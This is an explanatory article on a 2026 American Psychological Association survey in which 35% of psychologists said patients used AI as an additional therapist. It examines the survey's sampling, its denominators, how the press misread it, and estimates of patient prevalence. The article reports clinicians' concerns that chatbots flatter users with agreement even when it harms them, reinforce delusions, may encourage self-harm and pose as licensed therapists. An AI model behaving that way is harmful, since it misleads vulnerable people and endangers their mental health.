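# The 2026 survey in which one in three psychologists said patients use AI as a second therapist

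## What did the survey ask, and what did psychologists answer?

The Chatbots and Mental Health Survey is a 2026 poll of psychologists in the United States about their patients' use of artificial intelligence (AI). The American Psychological Association (APA), the country's largest professional organisation for psychologists, ran it online from 9 to 26 April and published the results on 16 June. Its best-known result is that 35% of the psychologists said they had patients who used AI as an additional mental health professional. Scientific American brought that figure to the general public in a June 2026 article headlined "1 in 3 psychologists say their patients use AI as a second therapist". In the article, Arthur Evans, the APA's chief executive, called some features of chatbots "antithetical" to what a clinician would do. The survey cannot establish whether he is right, because it collected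 psychologists' observations and opinions about patients and did not test any chatbots.

Most of the numbers come from an American Psychological Association press release, *Psychologists say patients are turning to chatbots as mental health professionals*. The release is for a longer report, which Psychiatric Times' *AI Chatbots and the Erosion of Therapeutic Discomfort* (2026) cites as *Patients are bringing AI to therapy*. News outlets and trade publications reported more figures, and in a few places they changed the meaning of a number.

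### The psychologists and the programs

The survey had 1,242 respondents, or 6.3% of the eligible psychologists the APA had invited. All of them held a doctorate and provided direct patient care, according to epocrates' *APA issues guide on safer patient AI use in mental health* (2026), a summary for clinicians. Psychologists assess and treat mental health conditions mainly by talking with patients. Psychiatrists are physicians who can also prescribe drugs, and they have a separate body, the American Psychiatric Association, which has the same initials and ran its own 2026 survey about AI. Both surveys produced a figure of 77%, which makes them easier to confuse. In the psychiatrists' survey, 77% wanted AI therapy apps to need clearance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US regulator of drugs and medical devices.

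A chatbot is a program that holds a conversation in ordinary language. The best-known ones now run on large language models, which developers first train on enormous amounts of text to produce likely continuations, and then train further to give answers people want. When a user types a message, the model generates a reply a small piece at a time, based on the conversation so far. Because nobody wrote the reply in advance, the same chatbot can respond to an account of a panic attack and to a question about taxes, but no clinician has checked the reply before the user reads it.

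Companies build general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude for many tasks, and many people use them for emotional support. A purpose-built mental health chatbot is designed to deliver psychological support or exercises. It may use a large language model or follow rules that pick among prewritten replies. The American Psychological Association (APA) made much the same distinction in its *APA Health Advisory on the Use of Generative AI Chatbots* (2025), seven months before it published the survey. It put ChatGPT and Character.AI, a service on which users talk to invented characters, in the general-purpose group and wrote that such products have little or no evidence behind them. Its examples of apps for emotional well-being were Woebot, whose maker says it works by rules, and Sonia, which uses generative AI. The APA considers some apps of this type to be based on established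 theories and expert advice, while others disclose less about how they work.

Neither general-purpose chatbots nor wellness apps, as the advisory defines them, have a regulator's approval as treatments. Chatbot makers do not claim to address mental health. Wellness app makers do, but they avoid medical claims, so their apps are not subject to the rules for medical devices. The advisory did not cover the few digital products that the FDA has approved as therapies.

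The survey's percentages do not separate these products. EMARKETER's *Three-quarters of psychologists say patients discuss AI during therapy sessions*, a market research briefing, notes that it is unclear whether patients were using specialised tools or general-purpose chatbots. A psychologist could have answered "yes" about a patient who practises breathing exercises in an app that psychologists helped to write, or about one who confides in ChatGPT. The second case is probably more common because, as EMARKETER also notes, general-purpose products are far better known and easier to access. However, this is an inference from the market that the survey responses do not confirm.

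### What patients used AI for

Some of the survey's percentages are out of all the psychologists who answered, while others are out of only those whose patients had ongoing conversations with chatbots.

| What psychologists reported about their patients | Share of all 1,242 respondents | Share of psychologists whose patients had ongoing chatbot conversations |
|---|---|---|
| **Uses of AI** | | |
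| Discussed using AI (any purpose) | 77% | |
| To self-diagnose | 39% | |
| To act as an additional mental health professional | 35% | |
| For self-discipline, affirmations or behavioural reminders | 34% | |
| To assist with treatment | 33% | |
| For fun | 33% | |
| For friendship | 22% | |
| For an intimate relationship | 13% | |
| **What psychologists discussed or noticed** | | |
| Patients talked about their mental health with a chatbot | | 71% |
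| Patients felt supported or validated | | 68% |
| Positive communication with a chatbot | | 49% |
| Patients used chatbots to reinforce healthy coping skills | | 41% |
| Patients were developing a level of dependency | | 36% |
| Unhealthy communication with a chatbot | | about 25% |
| Patients were developing distorted thinking or delusions | | 15% |

The 77% at the top is about 956 psychologists. It appears to cover anyone who reported at least one of the uses beneath it. Dolan (2026), in *Psychologists warn of a sycophancy trap*, describes it as the share whose patients spoke with them about using AI for mental health purposes. HMP Global (2026), a company that runs health care conferences, lists those purposes as support, diagnosis, conversation or companionship. On that broader reading, a psychologist whose only example was a lonely patient chatting with an invented character would count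 towards the 77%, although many people would not call that seeking mental health care.

The 77% figure also counts only psychologists whose patients told them about using AI. Scientific American left out this condition when it said psychologists reported that their patients "are using AI". A psychologist whose patients consult ChatGPT every evening but never mention it falls in the other 23%. Among the psychologists who answered, the true share with at least one patient using AI is therefore very likely above 77%.

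Psychologists could report several uses, and most of those who reported any must have reported more than one. The seven specific uses add up to 209%, so if the overall figure covers all of them, psychologists with any such patient reported about 2.7 uses on average. Because the answers overlap so much, the 35% and the 33% can't be added together to show that a majority had patients in some kind of AI treatment. The order of the list also deserves little weight, since the five most common answers, led by self-diagnosis, are within six percentage points of one another.

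About 435 psychologists, or 35%, reported that patients used AI "to act as an additional mental health professional", in the APA's wording. Scientific American used "second therapist" in its headline and "auxiliary therapist" in the body of the article. Both are fair paraphrases as long as the reader remembers that the AI is "additional" because every patient in these data already has a psychologist. People who talk to a chatbot because they cannot afford or do not want a therapist could not appear in the survey unless they later became a psychologist's patient.

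The phrase describes the role a psychologist thinks a patient gives to a program, whether or not the program performs it well. It sets no minimum amount of use, and a psychologist can say yes because of a single patient. Someone who confides in a chatbot every night would qualify, and someone who asked it for a second opinion after one frustrating session might too.

In a related answer, 33% said patients used AI to assist with their treatment, which Dolan describes as help with ongoing therapy or treatment plans. The two answers are presumably meant to distinguish patients who use a chatbot for help with an exercise the psychologist set from patients who bring it the problems themselves. In practice, these uses must be hard to separate, because a patient who asks for help with a worksheet about anxious thoughts can easily end up discussing the thoughts. Two psychologists hearing the same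 story might well choose different answers, or choose both.

*Most Psychologists Say Their Patients Use AI for Mental Health Support* (2026), a post on the health policy blog Health Populi, presents the figures for fun, friendship and intimate relationships as shares of the 35% of psychologists whose patients were already using AI to augment their treatment. But the APA's release gives them as shares of psychologists in general and turns to the smaller group only afterwards. If 13% of all respondents had a patient in an intimate relationship with a chatbot, that is about 161 psychologists, whereas 13% of the smaller group would be about 57.

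Even the figure of 161 may suggest something more definite than psychologists meant. *American Psychological Association warns against AI therapy*, published by Wysa, a company that sells a mental health chatbot, quotes the item as "intimate or relationship-like". If psychologists saw that wording, it covers much more than romance, and some of the 13% might have been describing relationships that others would call friendships.

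### What psychologists noticed when the conversations continued

The most alarming numbers in the coverage, on dependency and delusions, come from the smaller group of psychologists. The APA doesn't give the size of that group in its release, and sources describe it differently. The APA describes it as psychologists whose patients had ongoing conversations with chatbots. Scientific American describes it as those whose patients use AI "for therapy or companionship", and epocrates as clinicians whose patients used chatbots socially or as a mental health aide.

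Two assumptions give a range for the group's size. If having a patient who uses AI as an additional professional was enough to put a psychologist in the group, it included at least 35% of respondents, or 435 people. If everyone in it was also in the 77%, it included at most 956. On those assumptions, the 36% of the group who saw dependency were between 157 and 344 psychologists, or 13% to 28% of all respondents. The 15% who saw distorted thinking or delusions were between 65 and 143, or 5% to 12% of all respondents.

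Those ranges are wide, but they show that some accounts are wrong because they omit the denominator. Wysa writes that 36% of psychologists had patients who appeared dependent on a chatbot, and Dolan attributes the 15% to "the respondents". Both percentages are too high for the full sample unless nearly every psychologist in it belonged to the subgroup, which the 77% rules out. Health Populi makes a different error with the dependency figure, writing that a third of clinicians "are concerned" that patients might become dependent, when the APA was reporting what psychologists said was happening in patients they knew.

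According to the release, psychologists had "talked about or noticed" these things, which covers a patient's own account, a clinician's impression or something in between. The items on feeling supported depend mostly on the patient's account, since a psychologist can hardly observe a phone conversation at home with an AI. Reports of dependency and delusions would often depend on the clinician's judgement, which the patient would sometimes dispute.

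In this group, 71% of psychologists had patients who talked about their mental health with a chatbot. Up to 29% therefore knew only of patients whose continuing conversations were about something else, or did not know them to be about mental health. Some of the dependency that psychologists saw may have been on a chatbot used as a companion, so the 36% is not the share of "second therapists" on whom patients had come to rely too much.

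The two favourable results near the top of the list are 68% for feeling supported or validated and 41% for healthy coping skills. The 68% is harder to interpret. The APA presents the feeling as a benefit, and for a frightened or ashamed patient it may be one. But the APA also complains that general-purpose chatbots tend to agree with the user even when agreement does harm. A patient who feels validated may have received sound encouragement, or a chatbot may have told them that a former partner is to blame for everything. A psychologist can report the feeling without judging the advice. The 41% is better evidence of benefit because psychologists judged what the patients were doing with the program.

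Nearly twice as many psychologists reported positive communication between patients and chatbots (49%) as reported unhealthy communication (25%). A psychologist could have seen both, in different patients or in the same patient at different times. Because a psychologist with one example counts as much as one with ten, the figures do not show that good conversations outnumber bad ones by two to one.

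The APA wrote in its release that patients were developing "a level of" dependency, which could mean a patient feels uneasy without the chatbot or has stopped seeing friends. No published definition separates the two. The last item is even less precise because it joins distorted thinking and delusions with an "or". Distorted thinking, in the usual clinical sense, means habits such as treating one failure as proof that everything will fail, and it is common in ordinary depression and anxiety. A delusion is a false belief that persists despite contrary evidence, and it is a symptom of psychosis. Scientific American reported the 15% as "delusional thinking" and Wysa reported it as "delusional beliefs", both leaving out distorted thinking. Between 65 and 143 psychologists noticed one or the other. It is unknown how many of them had a patient with delusions, or whether the chatbot started the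 trouble, made it worse or only gave an already unwell patient somewhere to talk about it.

### What psychologists think about it

The APA also asked for opinions, this time from the whole sample.

| Opinion | Share of all 1,242 respondents |
|---|---|
| Chatbots may inadvertently reinforce negative behaviours or delusional beliefs | 97% |
| Today's chatbots cannot treat conditions with an appropriate amount of nuance | 94% |
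| Do not trust technology companies to protect patients' mental health data | 94% |
| Have concerns about certain patients using chatbots | 93% |
| Are concerned that AI companionship could harm users' social engagement | 93% |
| Chatbots may inadvertently encourage self-harm | 89% |
| Worry about chatbots posing as licensed therapists | 85% |
| Are comfortable with some patients using chatbots | 54% |
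| Are optimistic that chatbots will be able to help when no professional is available | 40% |
| Expect that patients will one day prefer therapy chatbots to human professionals | 24% |

The figure on company data comes from Dolan, and those on companionship and on posing as a therapist come from Health Populi. The rest are in the APA's release. Health Populi combines the 85% figure with a belief that the technology will never replace human therapists, but a psychologist can worry about fraudulent credentials without holding that belief.

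The psychologists' near-unanimity is partly due to how the statements were worded. To agree that chatbots *may inadvertently* do harm, a psychologist need only think it possible, which is hard to deny after several years of news reports about chatbots and suicidal users. Sources also differ on the wording of the most quoted item. The APA's release has "delusional beliefs", while Health Populi has "dysfunctional beliefs", a much wider category that would include a patient's conviction that nobody likes her. Agreement at 97% would be less remarkable with the second wording.

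The item on nuance is a stronger claim because it states, without a "may", what chatbots cannot do now. It also bears most directly on the idea of a second therapist. Of the psychologists who answered, 94% thought current chatbots could not treat conditions with the necessary nuance, and 35% had patients who were using one as an additional professional. At least 29% of the sample must be in both groups, so most psychologists with such a patient thought chatbots could not provide the nuance that treatment requires.

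While 93% of the psychologists had concerns about certain patients using chatbots, 54% were comfortable with some patients using them, so at least 47% held both positions. These positions are consistent, since a clinician might be content for a stable patient to rehearse a job interview with ChatGPT but alarmed if a patient with a history of psychosis did much the same thing. Evans told Scientific American that the results reflect psychologists' understanding that current chatbots are not up to the task of mental health support. That accurately summarizes the answers about treatment, but it is a little too severe as a summary of the whole survey, given that a majority were comfortable with some use and 41% of the smaller group had seen chatbots reinforce healthy coping.

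Many more psychologists worried about harm than reported seeing it. Almost all thought that chatbots may reinforce harmful behaviour or beliefs, but in the group best placed to see it, 15% had noticed distorted thinking or delusions and about a quarter had noticed unhealthy communication. The fears could still be well founded, because severe harm can be rare and still be the main reason for caution, and patients may hide it. The APA's release doesn't report how many psychologists had seen a chatbot encourage self-harm, so the 89% figure measures only how many were worried about it.

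Psychologists agreed less on the two questions about the future. The 40% who were optimistic were considering cases where no professional is available and the alternative to a chatbot may be no help, so they were not endorsing chatbots as a replacement for treatment. The APA suggests that their optimism may partly reflect tools based on psychological research, so some respondents may have been thinking of products very different from the ones their patients use.

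Of the psychologists surveyed, 24% expected patients to prefer chatbots one day, and the American Psychological Association infers from this that psychologists are generally confident in the benefits of human relationships. That reads a lot into a forecast of what patients will like, because people often prefer a cheaper or easier option that isn't better for them. A psychologist who feared this would happen could have agreed with the statement and still had complete confidence in human therapy.

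Dolan reports that early-career psychologists, who earned their doctorates within the past ten years, were less likely than their senior colleagues to believe that these tools could be used safely in a clinical setting. This contradicts the usual assumption that younger professionals are more relaxed about new technology. Dolan gives neither the size of the gap nor a reason for it. Newer psychologists may have more young patients and so hear more worrying stories, or they may fear a cheaper competitor more because they have more of their careers ahead of them. The survey answers don't show which explanation, if either, is right.

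Psychologists who used AI often were more hopeful about it. Among those who used it at work at least monthly, 79% thought it likely to make mental health professionals more effective. Using AI may have made them more hopeful, or they may have started using it because they expected it to be useful, and a single survey cannot show which. KIOS's *Psychologists are increasingly using — and worrying about — AI tools, poll finds* (2025) covered an earlier APA poll in which 56% of psychologists used AI tools in their practices, up from 29% a year before, and nearly a third used them monthly. Vaile Wright, who directs the APA's work on health care innovation, said that most were getting help with emails, homework assignments for patients, reports and notes. Psychologists can think highly of AI for these tasks and still worry about patients who confide in ChatGPT.

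## How far can the survey's figures be trusted?

The survey is good evidence of what 1,242 psychologists had heard from patients by April 2026. It is much weaker evidence about American psychologists in general, because about 94% of the eligible people the APA contacted did not complete it. Some answers also involve more guesswork than others, since a psychologist can simply report that a patient mentioned ChatGPT but has to judge whether the patient has come to depend on it.

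### Who answered

Dolan reports that the APA took names from state licensing board lists and its own membership database, and emailed 22,455 practitioners. Removing bounced emails and duplicate entries left 19,727 eligible people. The APA sent up to five reminders, and 1,242 psychologists had completed the online questionnaire by 26 April. That is 6.3% of the eligible people, or 5.5% of the original list.

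In its release, the American Psychological Association describes the survey's sample as a "probability-based random sample". In such a sample, invitations go to people chosen at random from a list, and everyone on the list has a known probability of being chosen. This is better than posting a link online, where the people who see it may be very different from the profession as a whole. But the psychologists who were emailed an invitation could choose whether to answer, and roughly 15 out of 16 did not.

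Many Americans who say they have a therapist see a counsellor or a clinical social worker, and the APA did not survey those professions.

Pollsters can partly correct for nonresponse by weighting the answers. For example, if psychologists under 40 made up a fifth of the profession but only a tenth of the respondents, the pollster could count each of their answers about twice. Neither the APA in its release nor Dolan mentions weighting, so it is safest to read the percentages as unweighted shares of the people who answered. Weighting could not have solved the main problem, because it corrects for traits that the pollster knows about the whole profession, such as age or state, and the APA has no list of which psychologists are interested in AI.

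### What the margin of error leaves out

If the 1,242 respondents were a simple random draw from all psychologists, the usual 95% margin of error on the 35% who had patients using AI as an additional professional would be

1.96 × √(0.35 × 0.65 ÷ 1,242) ≈ 0.027,

or 2.7 percentage points either way, which puts the true share between about 32% and 38%. The margins are wider for the questions about patients with ongoing chatbot conversations, because fewer psychologists had such patients. If there were between 435 and 956 of them, the margin on the 36% who saw dependency is between 3.0 and 4.5 points.

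The formula accounts only for chance in who was sampled. It assumes that the 18,485 eligible psychologists who did not complete the survey would have answered much as the others did. If none of them had a patient using AI in this way, the roughly 435 psychologists who reported one would be about 2% of the eligible pool. If all of them had such a patient, the share would be about 96%. The survey cannot narrow that range without some assumption about the missing psychologists.

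Neither extreme is believable, because people don't divide that neatly when deciding whether to answer a questionnaire. If the true share were 2%, every psychologist with such a patient must have completed the survey, with none missing the email or being away on holiday, while 96% of their colleagues ignored it. If it were 96%, every psychologist without such a patient must have completed it.

Smaller differences in response rate are plausible, though, and they can change the result a lot. The table shows what the true share would be if psychologists with such a patient were more or less likely to answer than the rest.

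| Psychologists with such a patient were | Completion rate among them | Completion rate among the rest | True share with such a patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| three times as likely to answer | 14.5% | 4.8% | 15% |
| twice as likely | 10.4% | 5.2% | 21% |
| equally likely | 6.3% | 6.3% | 35% |
| half as likely | 4.3% | 8.5% | 52% |
| a third as likely | 3.6% | 10.7% | 62% |

Psychologists whose patients use AI as a second therapist could plausibly have answered an email about chatbots at a rate of 10%, compared with 5% for other psychologists. In that case, the true share of psychologists with such patients would be one in five, not one in three.

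If the invitation carried the survey's name, psychologists knew that it was about chatbots before deciding whether to take part. Those who had never heard a patient mention a chatbot might well have assumed the survey was meant for other people, and so been less likely to respond than those with something to report. Psychologists who follow AI closely are probably also more likely to ask patients about it, and so to learn of use that a colleague would miss. Both effects would push the 35% up.

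Workload could have the opposite effect, because psychologists who see more patients are more likely to treat one who uses AI but have less time for surveys. On balance, 35% is more likely to overestimate than underestimate the share of psychologists who know they have such a patient, though the published information about the survey isn't enough to be sure. It still underestimates the share who have one, because some patients don't tell their psychologist that they use AI.

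A low completion rate is a reason to word a survey's conclusions carefully, though it does not prove that the survey is biased. When the University of Bath surveyed its students about using AI for mental health, 2,020 responded, or 9.1% of those invited. According to UA.News' *Quarter of Bath students used AI for mental health support*, the researchers warned that their results might not hold for students across the United Kingdom because of the low response rate and because they had surveyed only one university. The APA's rate was lower still. Its release gave the rate at the end, but referred to "psychologists" at the top without any such warning.

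### Psychologists' own use of AI

It is harder to tell how an interest in AI would have affected the opinion questions, because people who like AI and people who fear it can both be interested in it. Psychologists have lately shown more of both attitudes. In the APA's practitioner polls, the share using AI tools at work nearly doubled between 2024 and 2025, to 56%. heise online's *AI in psychotherapy* reports that over the same year the share concerned about inaccurate output rose from 44% to 60%, and the share concerned about unpredictable harm to society rose from 54% to 64%.

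Within the 2026 survey, frequent users of AI were more hopeful, but across the profession worry rose as use spread, so it is hard to explain the psychologists' caution as simple unfamiliarity. Many of the new users may have tried AI on a report or an email and found made-up information in the result. That would give them a good reason to distrust a chatbot's facts, but they would learn little about how it responds to someone in distress.

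The APA's release did not include the share of 2026 respondents who use AI themselves. A share far above 56% would suggest that AI users had been keener to take the survey, although a year of further growth in AI use could also explain some of the gap.

Another survey's figures on clinicians' own use of AI have also been unreliable. In April 2026, the American Psychiatric Association reported in *Survey of APA Members Reveals Optimism, Concern About Use of AI* (2026) that 26% of psychiatrists used AI for clinical notes and 16% for administrative tasks. It later corrected those figures to 20% and 12% in *How AI is Being Used in Psychiatry* (2026), noting that the data had changed in June. The corrected version reports that 40% have not used AI in their practice, but still opens by stating that most psychiatrists do not use it. Both could be true if many had tried it and stopped.

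### What a psychologist can know about a patient's chatbot

The most reliable results are those about what patients said in sessions, because psychologists were reporting conversations they took part in. They needed no special expertise to notice a patient saying "I asked ChatGPT about this". They could still misremember, and the APA's release gives no time limit, so a remark from 2023 might count as much as one from the week before. The 77% figure and the 39% figure on self-diagnosis are mostly based on this kind of report. The 35% figure takes a little more interpretation, since few patients are likely to say outright that they use AI as an additional mental health professional.

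The figures on dependency and delusions record psychologists' conclusions. Psychologists are trained to recognise delusions, so the 15% who noticed delusions or distorted thinking deserve to be taken seriously about their patients' state of mind. They would find it much harder to judge what the chatbot contributed, because for that they would want to know how the patient was before the conversations began and, ideally, to read the conversations. A psychologist who believes that chatbots can feed delusions, as nearly all the respondents did, may also be quicker to blame the chatbot when a patient who uses one gets worse.

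The APA calls dependency and delusions "negative side effects to engaging with chatbots", which implies that chatbots caused them. The survey can't show this because it had no comparison group of similar patients who did not use chatbots. Scientific American more carefully wrote that the delusional thinking was "associated with" AI use, although many readers will still take that to mean AI caused it.

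Psychologists could respond to the statements about what chatbots "may inadvertently" do without having a patient who uses one. Their opinions are still useful, since they know what a suicidal person might take from a careless reply. But they are not experts in how often chatbots give careless replies, and researchers can measure that better by sending chatbots messages and reading the replies.

### The profession's stake in the answers

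The APA represents psychologists, who sell a service that chatbots imitate for little or no money. Balick (2026), who gives talks to therapists about AI, writes in *Clients are supplementing therapy with AI* that therapists worry about chatbots partly for "self-interested reasons". According to Balick, the profession had felt safe from automation but would become vulnerable if chatbots turned out to be clinically helpful.

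The APA also has an interest in the results. It published a guide to AI-generated advice with the survey, and Scientific American reports that it had recently launched a "digital badge" programme to review and rate digital mental health tools. Both look more necessary if many patients rely on unsuitable products.

Psychologists gain nothing obvious by reporting that a patient uses AI as a second therapist, so self-interest is a poor reason to doubt the 35% figure. It is a better reason to be careful with their opinions, particularly the 94% who said that today's chatbots cannot treat conditions with enough nuance. People in most occupations would say something similar about a machine that might replace them. The psychologists could also be right, and there is no way to tell from the survey whether their answer reflects self-interest or sound judgment.

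The APA's release includes several findings that would be awkward for a profession that only wanted to raise the alarm. Some psychologists had patients who felt supported by chatbots or used them to reinforce healthy coping skills, and more than half of all respondents were comfortable with some use. The optimism about chatbots where no professional is available is less clearly against the APA's interest, because the APA wants companies to develop such tools with mental health scientists.

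Comparing two other professions, counsellors and psychiatrists, gives a rough test of the self-interest theory. Psychiatrists can prescribe drugs, so they should have less to lose from chatbots than counsellors do. Both groups took part in a project with NBC's New York station in early 2026. The American Counseling Association's *New Survey Reveals Professional Counselors Concerns About Consumers Use of AI* (2026) reports that nearly 71% of counsellors believed AI would decrease overall mental health, compared with 50% of psychiatrists. Self-interest could explain the gap. It could also be that counsellors understand better what chatbots get wrong, because they spend their working days talking with clients.

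Recruitment could also account for some of the gap, because the American Counseling Association's invitation gave worried counsellors a reason to respond. The association asked members to take an "opinion survey" and told them that their views could act as an "early warning" about harm as well as point to areas of great potential.

### How other surveys of clinicians compare

The closest match to the APA's 77% comes from Europe. It's Complicated, a Berlin company that connects clients with therapists, surveyed 300 therapists for a report it published in November 2026. Balick, who contributed a comment to that report, writes that 72% of them had at least one client who talked in a session about using AI for mental health. The margin of error for 300 people is about five points, so the two results are compatible, even though the surveys were done on different continents and at different times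 of year.

Balick adds that the European figure had been 65% a year earlier. The rise may be real, but chance could have produced it, because *It's Complicated AI Report 2025* (2025) included only 80 therapists, which gives a margin of error of more than ten points.

In February 2026, two months before the APA's survey, ICANotes, which sells electronic health records software, commissioned an American poll of 174 licensed mental health clinicians. Znewsservice's *Majority of Clinicians Warn AI Emotional-Support Tools May Delay Mental Health Treatment* reports that 45% were aware of clients who used AI for emotional or mental health support. Yet about 60% said that patients told them about such use consistently, occasionally or rarely. Some clinicians must therefore have said that patients told them about using AI, but not that they were aware of clients who used it. They may have been thinking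 of different periods or different patients. The two questions produced answers about 15 points apart among the same clinicians, a gap over five times the margin of error on the APA's 35%.

The three surveys together make it likely that a large share of therapists, perhaps half to three quarters, have heard a patient talk about using AI. Their agreement is only limited reassurance, because all three relied on clinicians who chose to respond. If clinicians with a story about chatbots are more likely to respond, all three estimates will be too high, and comparing them won't reveal the error.

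A separate survey by the Society of Digital Psychiatry also produced a "one in three" figure, but for a different question. The society collected 97 submissions from members in January and February 2026. JMIR Publications' *The Society of Digital Psychiatry AI Psychosis Survey Results* reports that a third of mental health professionals have encountered patients using AI for mental health purposes. But the society had asked members whether they had treated any cases in which AI or chatbots influenced a patient's "beliefs or symptoms". Of the 93 who answered, 31 said yes, and the published result also counts cases they knew of through a close colleague.

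That question is closer to the APA's item on distorted thinking and delusions than to its item on AI as an additional professional. The society's figure of a third is about twice the APA's 15%, but its question was broader, since a chatbot that talked a patient out of a panic attack would also have influenced symptoms. About 40% of the society's members were more optimistic about AI's benefits than concerned about its risks, while 17% were more concerned than optimistic. People who join a society for digital psychiatry presumably like technology more than most clinicians do, so the contrast with the APA's results illustrates how much survey results depend on who answers.

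The American Counseling Association surveyed more than 770 counsellors and reports that more than 52% of "consumers" have used AI to self-diagnose and nearly 48% have used it in place of a professional counsellor. Counsellors cannot know what share of the public does either of these things. The percentages probably describe counsellors who had seen or heard of such cases, although the published wording makes them look like figures for the population. If so, the 52% would be comparable with the 39% of psychologists in the APA's survey.

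The British Psychological Society polled 197 psychologists, counsellors and psychotherapists. *Psychologists warn of risks as AI use for mental health rises 49%* (Newton, 2026) reported in October that they had seen a 49% rise in the number of patients using AI over twelve months. To measure such a rise, the society would have needed two counts of these patients from each practitioner, one current and one from a year earlier. The figure may instead mean that 49% of practitioners had noticed an increase of some size, which would be a far less dramatic result.

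The other British figures are also puzzling. Clarke's *Psychologists issue warning over AI chatbots giving ‘harmful’ mental health advice* reports that seven in ten practitioners were concerned about clients using AI for mental health support, yet 80% were concerned that clients were becoming too reliant on it and 88% about the lack of clinical oversight. The larger percentages may be shares of the practitioners who had already said they were concerned. Comparing the 80% with the APA's 36% would not show that British patients are twice as dependent, because the British practitioners were reporting a worry while the American psychologists were describing patients.

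The American Psychiatric Association's survey is the largest of the group. More than 2,000 members in the United States and Canada answered it between 10 January and 1 February 2026. Its published results cover psychiatrists' own use and opinions, so they cannot confirm or contradict the 35% figure. They do suggest that the psychologists' survey would have got a less one-sided verdict on treatment if it had asked a different question. Majorities of the psychiatrists thought AI would be useful in treating anxiety (59%), depression (54%) and addiction (51%), although 59% thought it would not be useful for eating disorders. They also split almost evenly between calling AI-assisted treatment riskier than traditional approaches (40%) and expecting AI to make professionals more effective (38%). A psychiatrist could hold any of these views and still agree with the 94% of psychologists, because the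 psychologists were judging the nuance of today's chatbots, while the psychiatrists were considering what AI in general might do for a particular disorder.

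## How many patients does "one in three psychologists" stand for?

The 35% is the share of psychologists with at least one patient who used AI as an additional professional, but it is easily mistaken for a share of patients. The technology news site Decrypt made this mistake when it wrote that 35% of patients reported using AI this way. The American Psychological Association's release makes the mistake easier because it uses an ambiguous phrase. It states that about a third of psychologists "said their patients are turning to AI", and "their patients" could mean one person or a whole caseload.

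The two readings imply very different numbers of patients. If each of the 1,242 respondents had 30 patients, they would have 37,260 in total. On Decrypt's reading, about 13,000 of those patients used AI as a second therapist. The survey result requires only 435, one for each psychologist who said yes.

### From psychologists to patients

A simple probability model gives an estimate between those two numbers. Let p be the share of patients who use AI as an additional professional and whose psychologist knows it. The chance that a given patient is not one of them is 1 − p. If a psychologist has n patients, and one patient's habits tell us nothing about another's, the chance that none of them is such a patient is (1 − p)^n. The chance that at least one is must therefore be

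1 − (1 − p)^n.

With n = 30, this equals 35% when

p = 1 − (1 − 0.35)^(1/30) ≈ 0.014.

So if 1.4% of patients, or one in 70, used AI as a second therapist and told their psychologist, 35% of psychologists would have at least one such patient. The same calculation for the 77% of psychologists whose patients had discussed using AI gives 4.8% of patients, or about one in 21.

| Patients per psychologist | Share of patients implied by the 35% | Share of patients implied by the 77% |
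|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2.1% | 7.1% |
| 30 | 1.4% | 4.8% |
| 50 | 0.9% | 2.9% |
| 100 | 0.4% | 1.5% |

The APA's release doesn't include the size of respondents' caseloads, so 30 is an assumption, though a reasonable one for full-time work. A psychologist who holds 25 sessions a week and sees half their patients weekly and the other half every two weeks has about 33 patients. A psychologist who sees patients one day a week might have ten. If respondents were thinking of everyone they had seen in the past two or three years, the last row of the table may be more accurate than the second.

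Caseload greatly changes the percentages but hardly affects how many patients per psychologist use AI as a second therapist. In every row, the 35% works out at about 0.43 such patients per psychologist, or roughly 530 across the whole sample. Under this model, about four in five of the psychologists who said yes had exactly one such patient.

### Where the model is too simple

The formula gives every psychologist the same caseload and the same chance of meeting a patient who uses AI. Real practices differ, partly because their patients differ in age. In *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues*, Diel, Weber and colleagues (2026) asked 812 patients at a German psychotherapy clinic whether they had ever consulted a chatbot about their mental health. Among those aged 18 to 29, 46% had, compared with 10% of those aged 60 or over. A psychologist at a university counselling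 centre will meet far more chatbot users than one who works with retired people.

This unevenness means that the model's 1.4% is too low. A second AI user in the same practice adds to the number of patients who use AI but not to the number of psychologists who have such a patient. Suppose half of all psychologists have no patients who use AI as a second therapist. For the overall figure to be 35%, 70% of the other half must have at least one, which requires 3.9% of their patients to use AI this way. The average across all patients is then 2.0%. Similarly, if a fifth of psychologists never hear about AI, the average needed to produce the 77% figure rises from 4.8% to 8.3%.

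The general reason is Jensen's inequality. Because (1 − p)^n curves upwards, its average over psychologists with different values of p is at least as high as its value at the average p. When p varies, more psychologists therefore have no such patient than the simple formula predicts, and the average p must be higher to produce the same 35%. Unequal caseloads have the same effect.

If each psychologist has 30 patients, the survey is compatible with anywhere from 1.2% to 35% of patients using AI as a second therapist. The lower limit is one such patient for each of the 435 psychologists who said yes. Decrypt's figure is the upper limit, and it would be right only if all the patients of those psychologists did this and no other patients did.

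### What patients report

Researchers can avoid the conversion by asking patients directly. Diel and colleagues asked adults on their first visit to the clinic between October 2025 and March 2026 whether they had ever consulted a chatbot about their mental health. They took every patient in turn instead of advertising for people with views on AI. Of the 812 who answered, all of whom had at least one diagnosed mental disorder, 245 (30.1%) had consulted one. Another 236 patients skipped the question, but the researchers predicted a nearly identical rate among them based on their age, sex and diagnoses.

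Some of the patients were already in psychotherapy, so they most closely match the people American psychologists were describing. Of the 155 in therapy who were included in the comparison, 49 (31.6%) had consulted a chatbot, compared with 29.5% of people who had been in therapy before and 27.3% of people who never had. (The article swaps the labels for users and nonusers in one sentence, but the totals show which is which.) Differences this small could easily be chance, so there is no sign that having a therapist keeps people away from chatbots.

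A single question to ChatGPT counted as use. Of the 812 patients, 148 (18%) said they had consulted a chatbot at least weekly over the previous three months. That figure is probably a better guide to how many could be said to have a second therapist.

An American survey produced a higher figure, 49%, which other writers have often misread. Rousmaniere, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ChatGPT may be the largest provider of mental health support*, surveyed 499 adults with ongoing mental health conditions through Prolific, a website that recruits people for online studies. Participants also had to have used a large language model in the past year, according to the abstract of the journal version, *Large language models as mental health resources* (2026). The 49% is therefore a share of AI users with a condition. A policy brief, *Generative AI as a de facto mental health provider*, leaves out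 that restriction and gives "rates approaching 49%" among people with existing mental health challenges. Decrypt made much the same mistake, applying a percentage from one group of people to a larger one.

The figure can be roughly converted using polling by the Pew Research Center. *Americans are increasingly using AI bots* (Guskin and Schreier, 2026) reports that Pew found 49% of American adults had used chatbots by 2026, up from 33% in 2024. If people with mental health conditions had taken up chatbots at the same rate as everyone else, between 16% and 24% of them would have used one for psychological support by February 2025, when Rousmaniere and colleagues did their survey. The true share may be higher, since people with such conditions could well be keener on chatbots than the average adult.

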